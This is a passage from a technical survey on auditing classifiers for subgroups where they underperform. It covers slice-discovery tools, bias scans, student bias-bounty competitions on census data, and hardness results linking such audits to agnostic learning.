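*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) looks for groups in data such as photographs and X-rays, which don't come with a table of features to combine. It uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. It then looks for clusters of images that have similar lists, true labels and predictions. The same network also converts text, so Domino can describe a cluster with the phrases whose numbers are closest to it.

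Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and one or more known groups with high error. Domino found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. The researchers created the groups by making a kind of image rare in the training data, making the label correlate with something irrelevant, or adding wrong labels. More or better training data could help with the first two, but some of the error from wrong labels is noise that no model can remove.

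Membership in Domino's groups can depend on the true label, which is the same problem as with "women" in the photograph example. One group in the paper contains X-rays showing a collapsed lung but no chest drain, a device used in treatment. A doctor cannot tell whether a new patient belongs to this group without knowing the diagnosis, and a model that always predicts a collapsed lung is right about every member. The auditor would have to drop the label from the description and train a competing model on all X-rays that show no chest drain.

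Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such clusters help people describe a model's failures correctly. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and showed groups of 20 images to 15 computer science students. Each group came from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's mistakes. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly, such as on photographs of broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general.

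Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs for a test. Of these, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about as often as all descriptions based on the two programs (61%). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs select the model's mistakes from within a group, even if the model does well on the rest of the group. The three students who looked at the same cluster all gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

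Even the correct descriptions are not certificates. Every image in a cluster contained the object, so a model that always reports the object would have made no mistakes on that cluster.

Later work has reduced the number of labels the search needs and tested it in other settings. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied mistakes in detecting toxic comments, with a person confirming which mistakes belong to the same group. They asked the person about the cases where a program was least certain, and reached competitive accuracy on several groups with 2–10% of the available membership labels. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a test in which two artifacts were related to the diagnosis in the training data but not in the test data. The search isolated every combination of the two. This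 comes closer to testing whether a search finds avoidable errors than coin-toss labels do, because a model that ignored the artifacts could do better. But a common measure, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) also uses, is how many of the ten most typical members of a discovered group belong to a planted one. A program can score well on it whether or not a better model exists.

### Scanning for groups with biased odds

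Subset scanning comes from work on detecting anomalies such as disease outbreaks. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) adapted it to look for groups whose predicted probabilities are too high or too low. A group can allow several values of each feature, such as "aged 20–40, at the northern or eastern clinic". Four features with five values each give 31⁴, or about 920,000, groups.

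If f assigns probability p to label 1, the odds are p/(1 − p). Zhang and Neill suppose that the correct odds in a group S are q times as high, which corresponds to the probability qp/(1 − p + qp). The score of the group is

max over q of Σ [yᵢ log q − log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)],

with the sum over its members. Each term is the log loss of f on one case minus the log loss of the corrected probability. The score is therefore the number of cases in the dataset times the gain under log loss, and the scan is a search for a group and a competing model together. The possible competing models are very simple, since each one only multiplies f's odds by a constant.

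The search improves one feature at a time. For a fixed q, each value of the feature adds its own amount to the score, so the best set contains exactly the values that add a positive amount. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) explains how this additive property allows fast scanning. As q moves away from 1, values drop out of the best set and do not return, so a feature with 20 values has at most 20 sets to check on each side of q = 1, instead of about a million. The result is exact for one feature when the others are fixed, but it may be only a local optimum for all features together, as with alternation between the group and the model.

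To check significance, Zhang and Neill draw new labels from f's own probabilities, so f is correct by construction, and run the scan again. They repeat this to see how high the best score gets by chance. In a simulation, they planted a bias in 100 cases spread over eight related combinations of three feature values. The scan recovered 75% of these cases on average, compared with 35% for a regression on the residuals.

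Zhang and Neill also applied the scan to 6,172 defendants, with probabilities based on their COMPAS risk groups. Among the 1,215 people with more than five earlier offenses, the average prediction was 60%, but 72% reoffended. For the 2,085 people with no earlier offenses, the figures were 38% and 29%. In both groups, the average prediction and the observed rate are on the same side of 50%, so correcting the probabilities would leave many of the yes-or-no predictions unchanged. Multiplying the odds by q changes a prediction only if the predicted probability p lies between 1/(1 + q) and 1/2. A multiplier of 1.7 turns 60% into 72%, but changes the prediction only for people between 37% and 50%. On held-out halves of their datasets, predictions for the groups they found were still biased in the same direction, but less.

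### Exact search for a single group

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) uses mixed-integer programming to find the group whose shares in two populations differ the most. A group is a combination of required attribute values, such as "women with a disability". One yes-or-no variable per attribute value records whether the group requires it, and linear constraints determine who belongs. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no other group of this kind differs more in the data.

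They tested this on US census data with 10,000 to 380,000 people and up to 14 attributes, which give more than 5 billion groups. With a 10-minute limit, the solver almost always found the best group, failing only in 13 runs on three datasets with many people and attributes. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. By their theorem, with 20 yes-or-no attributes, about 140,000 cases from each population are enough for a 90% probability that the largest difference in the data is at most 5 points too low. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) has since made the method available as a Python toolkit.

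An auditor could compare the cases f gets wrong with those it gets right and look for the group whose shares of the two differ most, but reversing f's labels on that group may not reduce mistakes. Suppose f makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 people, and a group contains 200 of the mistakes and 800 correct predictions. The group has 40% of the mistakes and only 8.4% of the correct predictions, a difference of nearly 32 points. Reversing f's labels on the group would fix 200 mistakes but create 800 new ones.

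The auditor can instead keep the constraints and maximize the gain from either reversing f or using a fixed competing model h. The solver then finds the best group of this kind exactly, but for only one competing model at a time, unlike the joint program for deferring to an expert.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it looks for | How thorough the search is | Does it include a competing model? |
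|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy Boost by Kim and colleagues | Features that predict the residual | Depends on the regression | Yes, with corrected scores |
| MCGrad by Tax and colleagues | Corrections that lower the log loss | Heuristic, with a check on validation data | Yes, with corrected scores |
| Slice Finder by Chung and colleagues | Large, simple groups with high loss | Stops after a set number of groups | No |
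| SliceLine by Sagadeeva and Boehm | High error, weighted against size | Exact up to the chosen depth and minimum size | No |
| Domino by Eyuboglu and colleagues | Clusters of similar images and errors | Heuristic | No, and groups may depend on the true label |
| Bias scan by Zhang and Neill | The largest log-loss gain from multiplying the odds | Exact for one feature at a time | Yes, with corrected probabilities |
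| Subgroup discrepancy by Němeček and colleagues | The largest difference in share between two populations | Exact if the solver finishes | No |

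## What happened when the search was tried on real data?

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested their framework on US census records, first with groups they chose, such as women and young people, and then with groups a program chose. In 2022 and 2023 they also assigned the search as coursework to university students.

### Adding known groups one at a time

The first experiments used 2018 data for four prediction tasks, each in a different state. The 11 groups were six racial categories, men, women and three age bands.

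| State | What the model predicts | People | Smallest group | Its members in the holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Employment | 196,966 | Two or more races, 829 | About 166 |
| Oregon | Income | 21,918 | Black, 311 | About 62 |
| Texas | Health coverage | 98,927 | Two or more races, 795 | About 159 |
| Florida | Travel time to work | 88,070 | Two or more races, 290 | About 58 |

Each experiment started from a decision stump, a decision tree with a single split. The researchers chose this weak model so that improvements would be easy to see. They used 80% of the data for training and the other 20% as the holdout set. For each group in turn, they trained a decision tree of depth 10 on the group's members alone. If the tree made fewer mistakes than the current model on the group's members in the holdout set, the program accepted the group and its tree and made any repairs that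 earlier groups needed.

After the program accepted a group's pair, the error on that group did not rise again. Globus-Harris and colleagues measured the error on the same holdout set that the program used to decide which pairs to accept, so the procedure guarantees this result. It made no such guarantee for groups the program had not yet reached, but their errors generally fell too. For example, a tree for women also applies to Black women and is probably better for them than the starting stump. These groups might benefit less if the starting model were stronger.

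Globus-Harris and colleagues explain that repairs were so common because the model already does well on a group whose pair the program has accepted, so a later change to the predictions for that group is more likely to make them worse.

The gap between training error and holdout error was wider for small groups, and it generally grew as the program accepted more pairs. Even in the last round, it was almost always below 10 percentage points and often below 5. That is still large compared with the gain from a typical pair, so training error is a poor guide to whether a pair improves the model.

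### The order of the groups

Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the New York experiment twice, with the groups in a different order each time. In one run the program accepted the trees for men and women and rejected those for white, Asian, middle-aged and multiracial residents. In the other run it did the opposite.

The final models differed by only 0.04 points in overall error, but on single groups they differed by between 0.8 points (women) and 6.5 points (Black residents). Globus-Harris and colleagues describe the results as quite similar, but the holdout set includes about 4,800 Black residents, so a difference of 6.5 points is about 310 people. The model that does better on this group, paired with the group, is a certificate against the other model. Its gain is the group's share of the data times the difference in error, 0.122 × 6.5, or about 0.8 points. The program can therefore go through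 all 11 groups and still produce a model that is clearly sub-optimal on one of them, because it tries only one new tree per group.

(The published differences cannot all be right. The three age bands together contain everyone, so their differences, weighted by size and with the right signs, should add up to the overall difference of 0.04 points. No choice of signs brings the total below about 0.9 points.)

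### Letting a program choose the groups

The researchers then ran the three-output search, with two regression trees of depth 7, on the income task in 13 states. It generally stopped after two to five rounds because it found no further improvement.

They compared the model from the automated search with the model they got by adding the 11 known groups one by one. Across 143 comparisons (11 groups in each of 13 states), the automated search's error was 1.8 points higher on average. It did better on five of the groups: women, young people, Black residents, Native residents and people of some other race. This is a respectable result for a search that wasn't set up to look for these groups, although its features included race, sex and age.

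The average gives a few hundred multiracial residents as much weight as all the women in a state. The search instead maximizes the overall gain, in which large groups count for more. Globus-Harris and colleagues do not report how the two methods compare on overall error.

The comparison also shows that the search can stop too early. When the one-by-one model really is more accurate on a group, that group and model form a certificate the search missed. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest running the automated search first and then adding the known groups.

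### A class exercise with a weak starting model

In spring 2022, 83 students in a course on ethical algorithm design at the University of Pennsylvania formed 36 teams to search for pairs, each consisting of a group and a model that does better on it. The course required only introductory programming. Each team worked alone, with a notebook that contained one of two census datasets, some search tools and the code for updating the model. The notebook reported holdout errors for rejected pairs as well as accepted ones, so teams could overfit to the holdout set.

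Nearly all of the most successful teams combined manual and automated work. Many had a program scan the data's columns for values on which the model did badly, then trained a new model on the people with those values. Globus-Harris and colleagues report that teams that combined the two approaches reduced the error further than teams that relied on algorithms alone, but they give no figures for this. The teams also chose their own methods, so those that combined the two may have done better because they put in more effort.

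The paper includes the full record of one successful team, whose 15 updates cut its model's error from 27.96% to 16.68%. The table shows six of those updates.

| Update | Group | Share of people | Error before | Error after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 52.38% | 28.66% | 17.34% | 5.93 |
| 2 | Women | 47.62% | 27.19% | 16.58% | 5.05 |
| 4 | Over 30, unpaid in a family business | 0.21% | 22.58% | 14.52% | 0.02 |
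| 5 | Self-employed, business not incorporated | 8.84% | 22.55% | 22.05% | 0.04 |
| 10 | General office clerks | 1.17% | 21.35% | 18.42% | 0.03 |
| 15 | Chosen by a classifier trained on the model's errors | 0.09% | 56.00% | 32.00% | 0.02 |

Men and women together make up the whole dataset, so after two updates the original model no longer made anyone's prediction. These updates account for 10.98 of the 11.28 points, or 97% of the fall. Performance was similar for both sexes before the updates and after them, so the team had mostly discovered that the starting model was weak. A single better model for everyone would probably have achieved nearly the same improvement.

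The other 13 updates are a better test of searching for groups, since they had to improve on a reasonable model. Together they lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points. The rounded percentages in the record are consistent with a holdout set of about 29,300 people. If that is its size, the first two updates removed about 3,200 mistakes and the other 13 removed fewer than 90. The pair for accountants with 40-hour weeks cut the mistakes from 64 to 62, and the pair for female secretaries also removed two. The last pair removed six mistakes among 25 people.

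A team that keeps trying will sometimes find a group and a model that remove two mistakes only by chance. Some of the later groups may be real, but the team would need new data to confirm them.

### A competition with a strong starting model

*Diversified Ensembling* describes a larger experiment from spring 2023, in which 139 students competed in teams for slightly over a month to improve the same model. The task was to use 21 features to predict the annual income of people in southern US states who earned up to $100,000. Of the 485,906 records, the organizers gave 70% to the teams for training, used 15% to decide which pairs to accept, and kept 15% for a final test.

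The shared model began as a gradient-boosted model with a fairly low error. The organizers expected teams to find improvements to it less and less often, so each team also had its own model, which started as a decision stump and which only that team's pairs could change. The program tried every submitted pair on both models. Grades depended partly on the team's own model, and improving the shared one earned extra credit.

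The teams submitted 6,914 pairs. One team submitted 3,137 of them through an automated brute-force search, which blocked the queue for everyone else. The teams' own models received 896 accepted updates, while the shared model received only 20, from 11 teams. Pairs that improve a stump are easy to find, but few improve a well-trained model.

The table shows the final errors of three models on each part of the data. (The paper calls them squared errors, but the assignment that Globus-Harris and colleagues gave the students specifies root mean squared error, so the figures are apparently in dollars.)

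| Model | Training | Used to accept pairs | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 15,425 | 16,900 | 17,010 |
| Best team's own model | 16,052 | 16,948 | 17,012 |
| Best model without subgroups | 15,707 | 16,998 | 17,039 |

The shared model beat every team's own model, a result Globus-Harris and colleagues emphasize, but its lead over the best team on the final test was less than $2 in $17,000, which could easily be chance. On the data used to accept pairs, the lead was $48. Nearly all of it disappeared on new people, probably because the shared model had fitted some chance patterns in those data.

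In the last row is a team whose accepted pairs all covered the entire dataset. It came fifth among the teams, only $28 behind the shared model, so looking for subgroups improved the overall error very little on this task.

Error still changed a lot for some of the accepted groups, and the improvements mostly held up on the test data. The exceptions were the first group accepted, which had less than 1% of the people, and the last, which had less than 0.1%. No update came after the last group's, so the competing model for that group apparently increased its error on the test data.

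The organizers also replayed the competition with other acceptance thresholds. A higher threshold led to a worse model, and a lower one led to overfitting. They recommend trying several values with trusted users before a competition starts and limiting how many pairs a team may submit per day.

### Manual and automated search

The class exercise compared automated and manual methods only informally, but there are figures from the 2023 competition. Excluding the brute-force team, 21.8% of submissions came from automated methods, such as clustering the cases with large errors. The program accepted 13.6% of the automated submissions and 25.8% of the manual ones.

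These rates mostly describe the teams' own models, which were weak enough at the start that many obvious groups succeeded. For the shared model, the paper classifies 3 of the 19 accepted pairs as automated. If automated pairs had been as likely to succeed as the others, we would expect about four of the accepted pairs to be automated. The difference is far too small to show that people search better than programs. The automated methods were also simple ones that students applied in 2023, so we can't use the result to predict how well current AI agents would do.

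About 85% of the teams used what they knew about incomes to choose groups. Of the groups that depended on sex, 96% selected women, and of those that depended on race, 39% selected African Americans. Students wrote that the model might do badly on these groups because discrimination affects their pay. But a model that uses a person's sex and race can learn that some groups earn less, and then predict their incomes as accurately as anyone else's. Globus-Harris and colleagues conclude that the teams had confused inequality in society with poor performance by the model.

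### Using the disagreement between two models

The best models in the competition had nearly the same error but made substantially different predictions for many people. The people on whom two models disagree can serve directly as a group to check. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein based an algorithm called Reconcile on this idea, and Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) were the first to test it on real data, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*.

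Suppose two models predict the probability that the label is 1. One candidate group contains the people for whom the first model's prediction is more than 0.2 above the second's, and the other contains those for whom it is more than 0.2 below. In either group, the models' average predictions differ by more than 0.2, so the true rate must be at least 0.1 away from one of them. Reconcile picks a group and a model whose average prediction is far enough from the group's true rate, and shifts that model's predictions for the whole group by the difference. As with other corrections to scores, the group and the shifted predictions are a certificate under squared error, but the yes-or-no predictions may not improve. Reconcile repeats this until the models disagree by more than 0.2 on less than 5% of people.

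Behzad and colleagues ran the search 4,517 times on five datasets, using pairs of models that had similar accuracy but disagreed on at least 5% of people. Each run took between one and seven rounds, while the theoretical limits were at least 344. On test data, the large disagreements disappeared in nearly all cases, and the typical squared error fell on every dataset.

The order in which models were reconciled also mattered on real data. Reconciling many models for an income dataset one after another gave a final squared error of 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another. On the only regression dataset tested, averaging the models' predictions worked better than reconciling them.

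Any second model of similar accuracy immediately gives an auditor two groups to test. The experiments used simple models, such as logistic regression and single decision trees, so large disagreements between them were easy to find.

### Can people understand the groups?

A certificate is valid even if no one can describe its group, but a description matters when someone has to act on the certificate, for example by collecting better data or telling the people affected.

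Groups that people build from a few columns of a table, such as people over 62 in the 2022 exercise, are usually easy to interpret. Automated scans of the columns also found interpretable groups, such as real estate agents. The groups found by the three-output search were hard to interpret because they depend on the minimum of two deep regression trees. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore described the search's effect through the errors on the 11 known groups. An auditor can see from these errors which known groups benefited, but not what the people in the discovered group have in common.

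The groups tend to get harder to understand as the search goes on, because each new one has to capture something that all the earlier ones missed. The team with 15 updates began with men and women. Its twelfth group was people born in California, Mexico or Southeast Asia who generally worked as medical technicians, and its last had no description except the classifier that produced it.

Even a readable rule may not select the group its author intended. In the 2023 competition, 222 of the submitted groups contained the entire dataset, and 42 of those were complicated combinations of conditions that included everyone. Another 95 groups, from 22 teams, used the feature for hearing loss, and all of them selected people without hearing loss, who make up about 98% of the population. The census codes hearing loss as 1 and its absence as 2, so the students may have misread the codes. A program that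 reports each group's size along with its rule would expose most such mistakes.

The repaired model can also be informative. In the New York employment experiment, repairs always sent young people back to the tree trained on young people, but spread members of the other groups over several trees. Globus-Harris and colleagues infer that being young matters more for predicting employment accurately than race or sex does. But the order of the groups affects the list, so this inference would be safer if it held for several orders.

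An auditor can also replace a complicated group with a simpler one that covers mostly the same people. The auditor then needs to check on holdout data whether the competing model still does better on the simpler group, because the improvement may lie among the people it leaves out.

People can't make sense of a rule written in terms of a photograph's pixels, so Globus-Harris and colleagues propose an interface in which a person marks examples that the model gets wrong and a program trains a rule to recognize similar ones. The program could then also train a competing model, so that people without technical skills could take part.

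### Contests judged by people

Most bias bounties so far have worked differently. They are modeled on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. JB Rubinovitz and Amit Elazari Bar On each proposed a version for biased algorithms in 2018. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), Kucenko, Dennler and He found five programs launched by November 2024 that paid outsiders to report bias. American organizations ran all five.

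Twitter held the first bias bounty in 2021, after users complained that its program for cropping pictures favored white faces. Participants received the code and had one week to submit a written account of a harm, with evidence. Four judges scored the entries by the type of harm, its severity, the number of people affected and several other criteria. One winning entry showed that the program favored emojis with light skin.

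That finding could not have been expressed as a group and a model, because there is no true label for how to crop a picture and so no error rate to lower. Judges can recognize harms of this kind, but they could hardly have read 6,914 entries, and a written report does not include a repaired model.

The other programs varied:

- In 2022 the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers, whose founders had run Twitter's contest, asked participants to build a model that labels faces by skin tone, gender and age. It scored the models partly on how much their accuracy differed between categories.
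- In 2024 the US Department of Defense asked the public to find biased answers from a language model through a chat window. The winner found discrimination against pregnant women, among other biases.
- Also in 2024, the security company Bugcrowd began offering private bias contests to its customers.
- The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran three contests in 2024. In some of them a holdout set decided the score, but the entries were predictions or whole models.

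The disclosed prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter divided its $7,000 among five winners, and about 25 other participants got nothing. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, the average payment for a security flaw is over $10,000. Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners of the public contests had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even though several contests required no programming.

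Critics of Twitter's contest pointed out that scoring by the number of people affected discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Paying in proportion to a pair's gain has the same effect. At $10,000 per percentage point of overall error removed, a pair that lowers the error by 10 points on half the population earns $50,000, and a pair that does the same on 0.5% of the population earns $500.

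## Why is the search as hard as learning in the worst case?

In the census experiments, the automated search usually stopped after a few rounds, even when a better model for a known group apparently still existed. For common kinds of groups and models, there is almost certainly no fast algorithm that finds a large certificate whenever one exists, because such an algorithm would also solve learning problems that researchers have strong reasons to believe are too hard for any fast algorithm.

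The obstacle is computing time rather than data. The calculation that gave 330,000 examples for groups defined by 20 yes-or-no attributes gives about 1.5 million for 100 attributes. But 100 attributes define about 5 × 10⁴⁷ groups, too many for any computer to check one by one. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, here the number of attributes and cases. A worst-case hardness result means that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every dataset, though one may still do well on a particular dataset.

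### Learning to beat a coin flip

If half the cases have label 1 and half have label 0, guessing is right 50% of the time. A weak agnostic learner only has to do somewhat better than this, and only when some model in the class does clearly better. For two numbers ε ≥ ε′ > 0, the requirement is:

if the best model in the class has an error of at most 1/2 − ε, return (with high probability) a model with an error of at most 1/2 − ε′.

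With ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.01, for example, the learner only has to return a model that is right 51% of the time when the best one is right 60% of the time. Agnostic learning requires much more than this, so proving that even weak agnostic learning is hard is a strong result.

A program that could always find certificates would be a weak agnostic learner. We can derive this directly from the definition of the gain. Take data with balanced labels, let f predict 0 for everyone, and allow only one group, the whole population. Then L(f) is 1/2, and the gain of a competing model h is

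μ(g) × (L(f, g) − L(h, g)) = 1 × (1/2 − L(h)).

A certificate with a gain of ε is therefore a model with an error of 1/2 − ε, so finding one in H means finding a model in H that beats a coin flip. Okoroafor similarly notes that when the only group is the whole population, the pair oracle's joint search over groups and models is ordinary ERM over H.

The labels do not have to be exactly balanced. If f always predicts the more common label, its error is at most 1/2, so a competing model with a gain of ε has error at most 1/2 − ε. If one label is much more common, f is already more accurate than random guessing.

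No audit is needed to reject a classifier that gives everyone the same label, but a classifier with low overall error can pose the same problem on one group. Suppose f is right about every patient except at one clinic, which has 10% of the patients. There, f always predicts "no complication", but half of the patients have one. The overall error of f is only 5%, and any gain has to come from this clinic because f makes no mistakes elsewhere. If some model has an error of 1% at the clinic, a pair with a gain of 4.9 points exists. But to find a gain of even half a point, the auditor must predict complications there with an error of at most 45%, which is 5 points better than a coin flip.

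### Why an accurate classifier needs a stronger learner

In the other direction, a weak agnostic learner can find certificates against a constant f on balanced labels, but it is little use against an accurate classifier. If f has an error of 5%, a model with an error of 48% beats a coin flip but is no evidence against f. If the best model in H has an error of 3%, the auditor can find a certificate for the whole population only with a learner that gets less than 2 percentage points above that error, which is full agnostic learning. In general, a learner that comes within α of the lowest error finds a gain within α of the largest.

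Training a model to predict f's mistakes does not avoid this, because the model then has to beat the rule "f is never wrong", whose error is also 5%. The auditor could give each mistake 19 times the weight of a correct prediction, so that mistakes make up half the total weight and a weak learner has something to find, but the group it finds may not be a certificate. In the earlier example, the classifier made 500 mistakes on 10,000 people, and one group contained 200 of the mistakes and 800 correct predictions. On the reweighted data, the rule "f is wrong exactly on this group" has an error of only 34%, the average of the 60% of mistakes it misses and the 8.4% of correct predictions it wrongly flags. Reversing f on the group would still add 600 mistakes overall.

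Boosting can close this gap. It runs a weak learner many times, each time putting more weight on cases that the model built so far handles badly, and combines the results into one model. *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (2008) proves that boosting can reach nearly the best accuracy in the class in agnostic learning. An auditor with a weak agnostic learner that works on all data could therefore build a full one and use it to audit accurate classifiers too. The boosted model is usually not in H, but a certificate can still use it unless the auditor insists on a model from H.

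However, the weak learner must also work on the reweighted data. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) point out in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* that some learners rely on a particular distribution of the features, which reweighting may destroy.

### Auditing for equal rates

The best-known result of this kind concerns a different audit, for gaps in acceptance rates or false positive rates. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, start from a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If all four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women at all. To catch such cases, an auditor has to look at combinations of attributes. (The problem has come up in court. As Hsu and colleagues recount, five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system, and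 the court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly out of concern that protected classes would multiply.)

Kearns and colleagues measure the unfairness of a classifier to a group g as

(share of people in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate|.

The unfairness measure, like the gain, gives less weight to small groups. The paper calls a group with an unfairness of at least γ a "certificate of unfairness" and proves that finding one is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of the class G. The learner has to predict the classifier's own decision using only the protected attributes.

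Here is an example with 1,000 loan applicants, half of whom the classifier accepts.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Outside the group | 360 | 440 | 800 |

The acceptance rate is 70% in the group and 50% overall, so the unfairness is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

One lemma shows that an unfair group can be used to predict the classifier's decisions. Suppose the overall acceptance rate is at most 1/2 and a group has unfairness γ. Then either the rule "accepted if in the group, otherwise rejected" or its opposite matches the classifier's decision for a share of people at least γ above the overall acceptance rate. In the example, this guarantees a match for at least 54% of people. The rule actually matches 140 acceptances and 440 rejections, or 58%.

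The other lemma turns a predictor into an unfair group. Suppose the acceptance rate is at least 1/2, and a rule matches the decisions for a share of people that exceeds the acceptance rate by γ. Then either the people the rule selects or everyone else form a group with an unfairness of at least γ/2, because at least one of the two parts must account for at least half the excess. In the example, 500 of the 1,000 people are accepted, and the rule matches 80 more decisions than that. Of these 80, 40 are extra acceptances inside the group and 40 are extra rejections outside it, so each part has an unfairness of 40/1,000, or 0.04.

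The theorem covers classifiers that accept exactly half of the people, the case in which both lemmas apply. It assumes that the complement of every group in G is also in G. Suppose an auditing algorithm finds a group with an unfairness of at least γ/2 − ε whenever some group has an unfairness of γ/2. It can then be used to learn a rule with an error of at most 1/2 − (γ/2 − ε) whenever some rule in G has an error of at most 1/2 − γ. Conversely, suppose a learner finds a rule with an error of at most 1/2 − (γ − ε) whenever some rule in G has an error of at most 1/2 − γ. It can then be used to find a group with an unfairness of at least (γ − ε)/2 whenever some group has an unfairness of γ.

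Hsu and colleagues later replaced the two inequalities with an exact formula. If p is the overall acceptance rate and s is the group's share of the population, then the share of decisions that the rule matches is

ps + (1 − p)(1 − s) + 2s × (acceptance rate in the group − p).

When p is 1/2, the first two terms add up to 1/2 for groups of any size, so the accuracy in the example is 50% + 2 × 4% = 58%. The most accurate rule and its opposite then have the largest unfairness. For other acceptance rates, the first two terms depend on the group's size, s, and the most accurate rule may not help find unfairness. If the classifier accepts 10% of people, predicting "rejected" for everyone is right 90% of the time but picks out no group. Hsu and colleagues therefore search a range of group sizes, one size at a time.

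An audit of false positive rates works the same way once the auditor removes everyone whose true label is 1, because the false positive rate is the acceptance rate among the people who remain.

### How an unfair group differs from a pair

A certificate of unfairness contains no competing model, and when it is based on acceptance rates, it doesn't depend on the true labels. Suppose the 500 accepted applicants in the example are exactly those who would repay a loan. The classifier then makes no mistakes, so there is no certificate of sub-optimality against it, but the group still has an unfairness of 0.04. A classifier can also have equal acceptance rates or equal error rates across groups and still make mistakes that a better model would avoid.

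Even so, each of these searches amounts to training a yes-or-no classifier. The searches differ in what the classifier has to predict and how accurate it has to be.

| What the auditor looks for | Cases used | Label to predict | Error to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in acceptance rates | Everyone | Whether f accepts | 50%, if f accepts half |
| A gap in false positive rates | People whose true label is 0 | Whether f accepts | 50%, if f accepts half of them |
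| A group and a better model, with two labels | Everyone | Whether f is wrong | The error of f |

The last column shows why weak learning is enough in the setting of Kearns and colleagues, where any rule that does better than chance reveals a gap. Searching for a better model is this easy only when f is wrong half the time.

### Hardness when the answer must have a certain form

The equivalence let Kearns and colleagues apply decades of results from learning theory. They conclude that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always perform these audits when the groups are conjunctions or halfspaces. A conjunction is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "female, over 65 and at the northern clinic". A halfspace is a classifier with a straight boundary. It adds up the features, each multiplied by a positive or negative weight, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a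 threshold.

Both are easy to learn when some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. For halfspaces, linear programming finds such a rule efficiently. But when no halfspace fits perfectly, finding a nearly best one may be intractable, as Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*.

Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* that, for any constants ε, δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that correctly classifies a fraction 1/2 + δ of a given set of labeled points, even if some halfspace correctly classifies a fraction 1 − ε. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra independently proved the same result, and their version also holds when every feature is yes-or-no. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem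 in NP, a class that includes thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems. So no efficient algorithm exists for finding such a halfspace unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

For conjunctions, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved a still stronger result in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. For any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that correctly classifies a 1/2 + ε fraction of the examples, even if some conjunction correctly classifies a 1 − ε fraction. Every conjunction is also a halfspace, so the problem remains hard even when the learner may choose a rule from a much richer class.

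For certificates, this means that efficient algorithms may fail to find a large gain even when one exists. Suppose f gives everyone the more common label and some halfspace classifies 99% of cases correctly. The labels in the hard datasets are nearly balanced, because otherwise a constant rule, which is also a halfspace, would do better than the theorem allows. Pairing the halfspace with the whole population therefore gives a gain of nearly 49 points. Yet unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a halfspace with a gain of even 1 point.

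The result for conjunctions matters for auditors who want groups that people can read. Suppose f always predicts 0 and the competing model always predicts 1. The mistakes of f are then exactly the examples labeled 1, so the gain of a group is L(f) minus the group's error as a predictor of the label. Finding a good conjunction is NP-hard even in this case, where the competing model is known and constant. The exact searches over combinations of attributes do not contradict this, because they handled a moderate number of attributes or limited the number of conditions, while the theorem is about how the running time grows with the number of attributes.

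The form of the answer matters in the proof for conjunctions because the proof uses the weights of the halfspace that the learner outputs. It starts from Label Cover, a problem in which one has to label the points of a network so that as many constraints as possible hold. The proof turns each instance of the problem into a set of labeled examples, so that a good labeling of the network becomes a conjunction that fits nearly all the examples. (The construction uses "or" instead of "and", which is equivalent after swapping yes and no.) If a halfspace does noticeably better than a coin flip on these examples, its largest weights give a labeling that satisfies a fair share of the constraints. A learner that found such halfspaces efficiently would therefore solve Label Cover, which is NP-hard.

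This argument depends on reading a solution to the puzzle from the weights of the model the learner returns. Nobody knows how to extract a solution if the learner returns a neural network or any other program. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the NP-hardness for halfspaces to learners that may compare a polynomial of any constant degree in the features with a threshold, but this still excludes most of the models an auditor might use.

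### Hardness whatever the form of the answer

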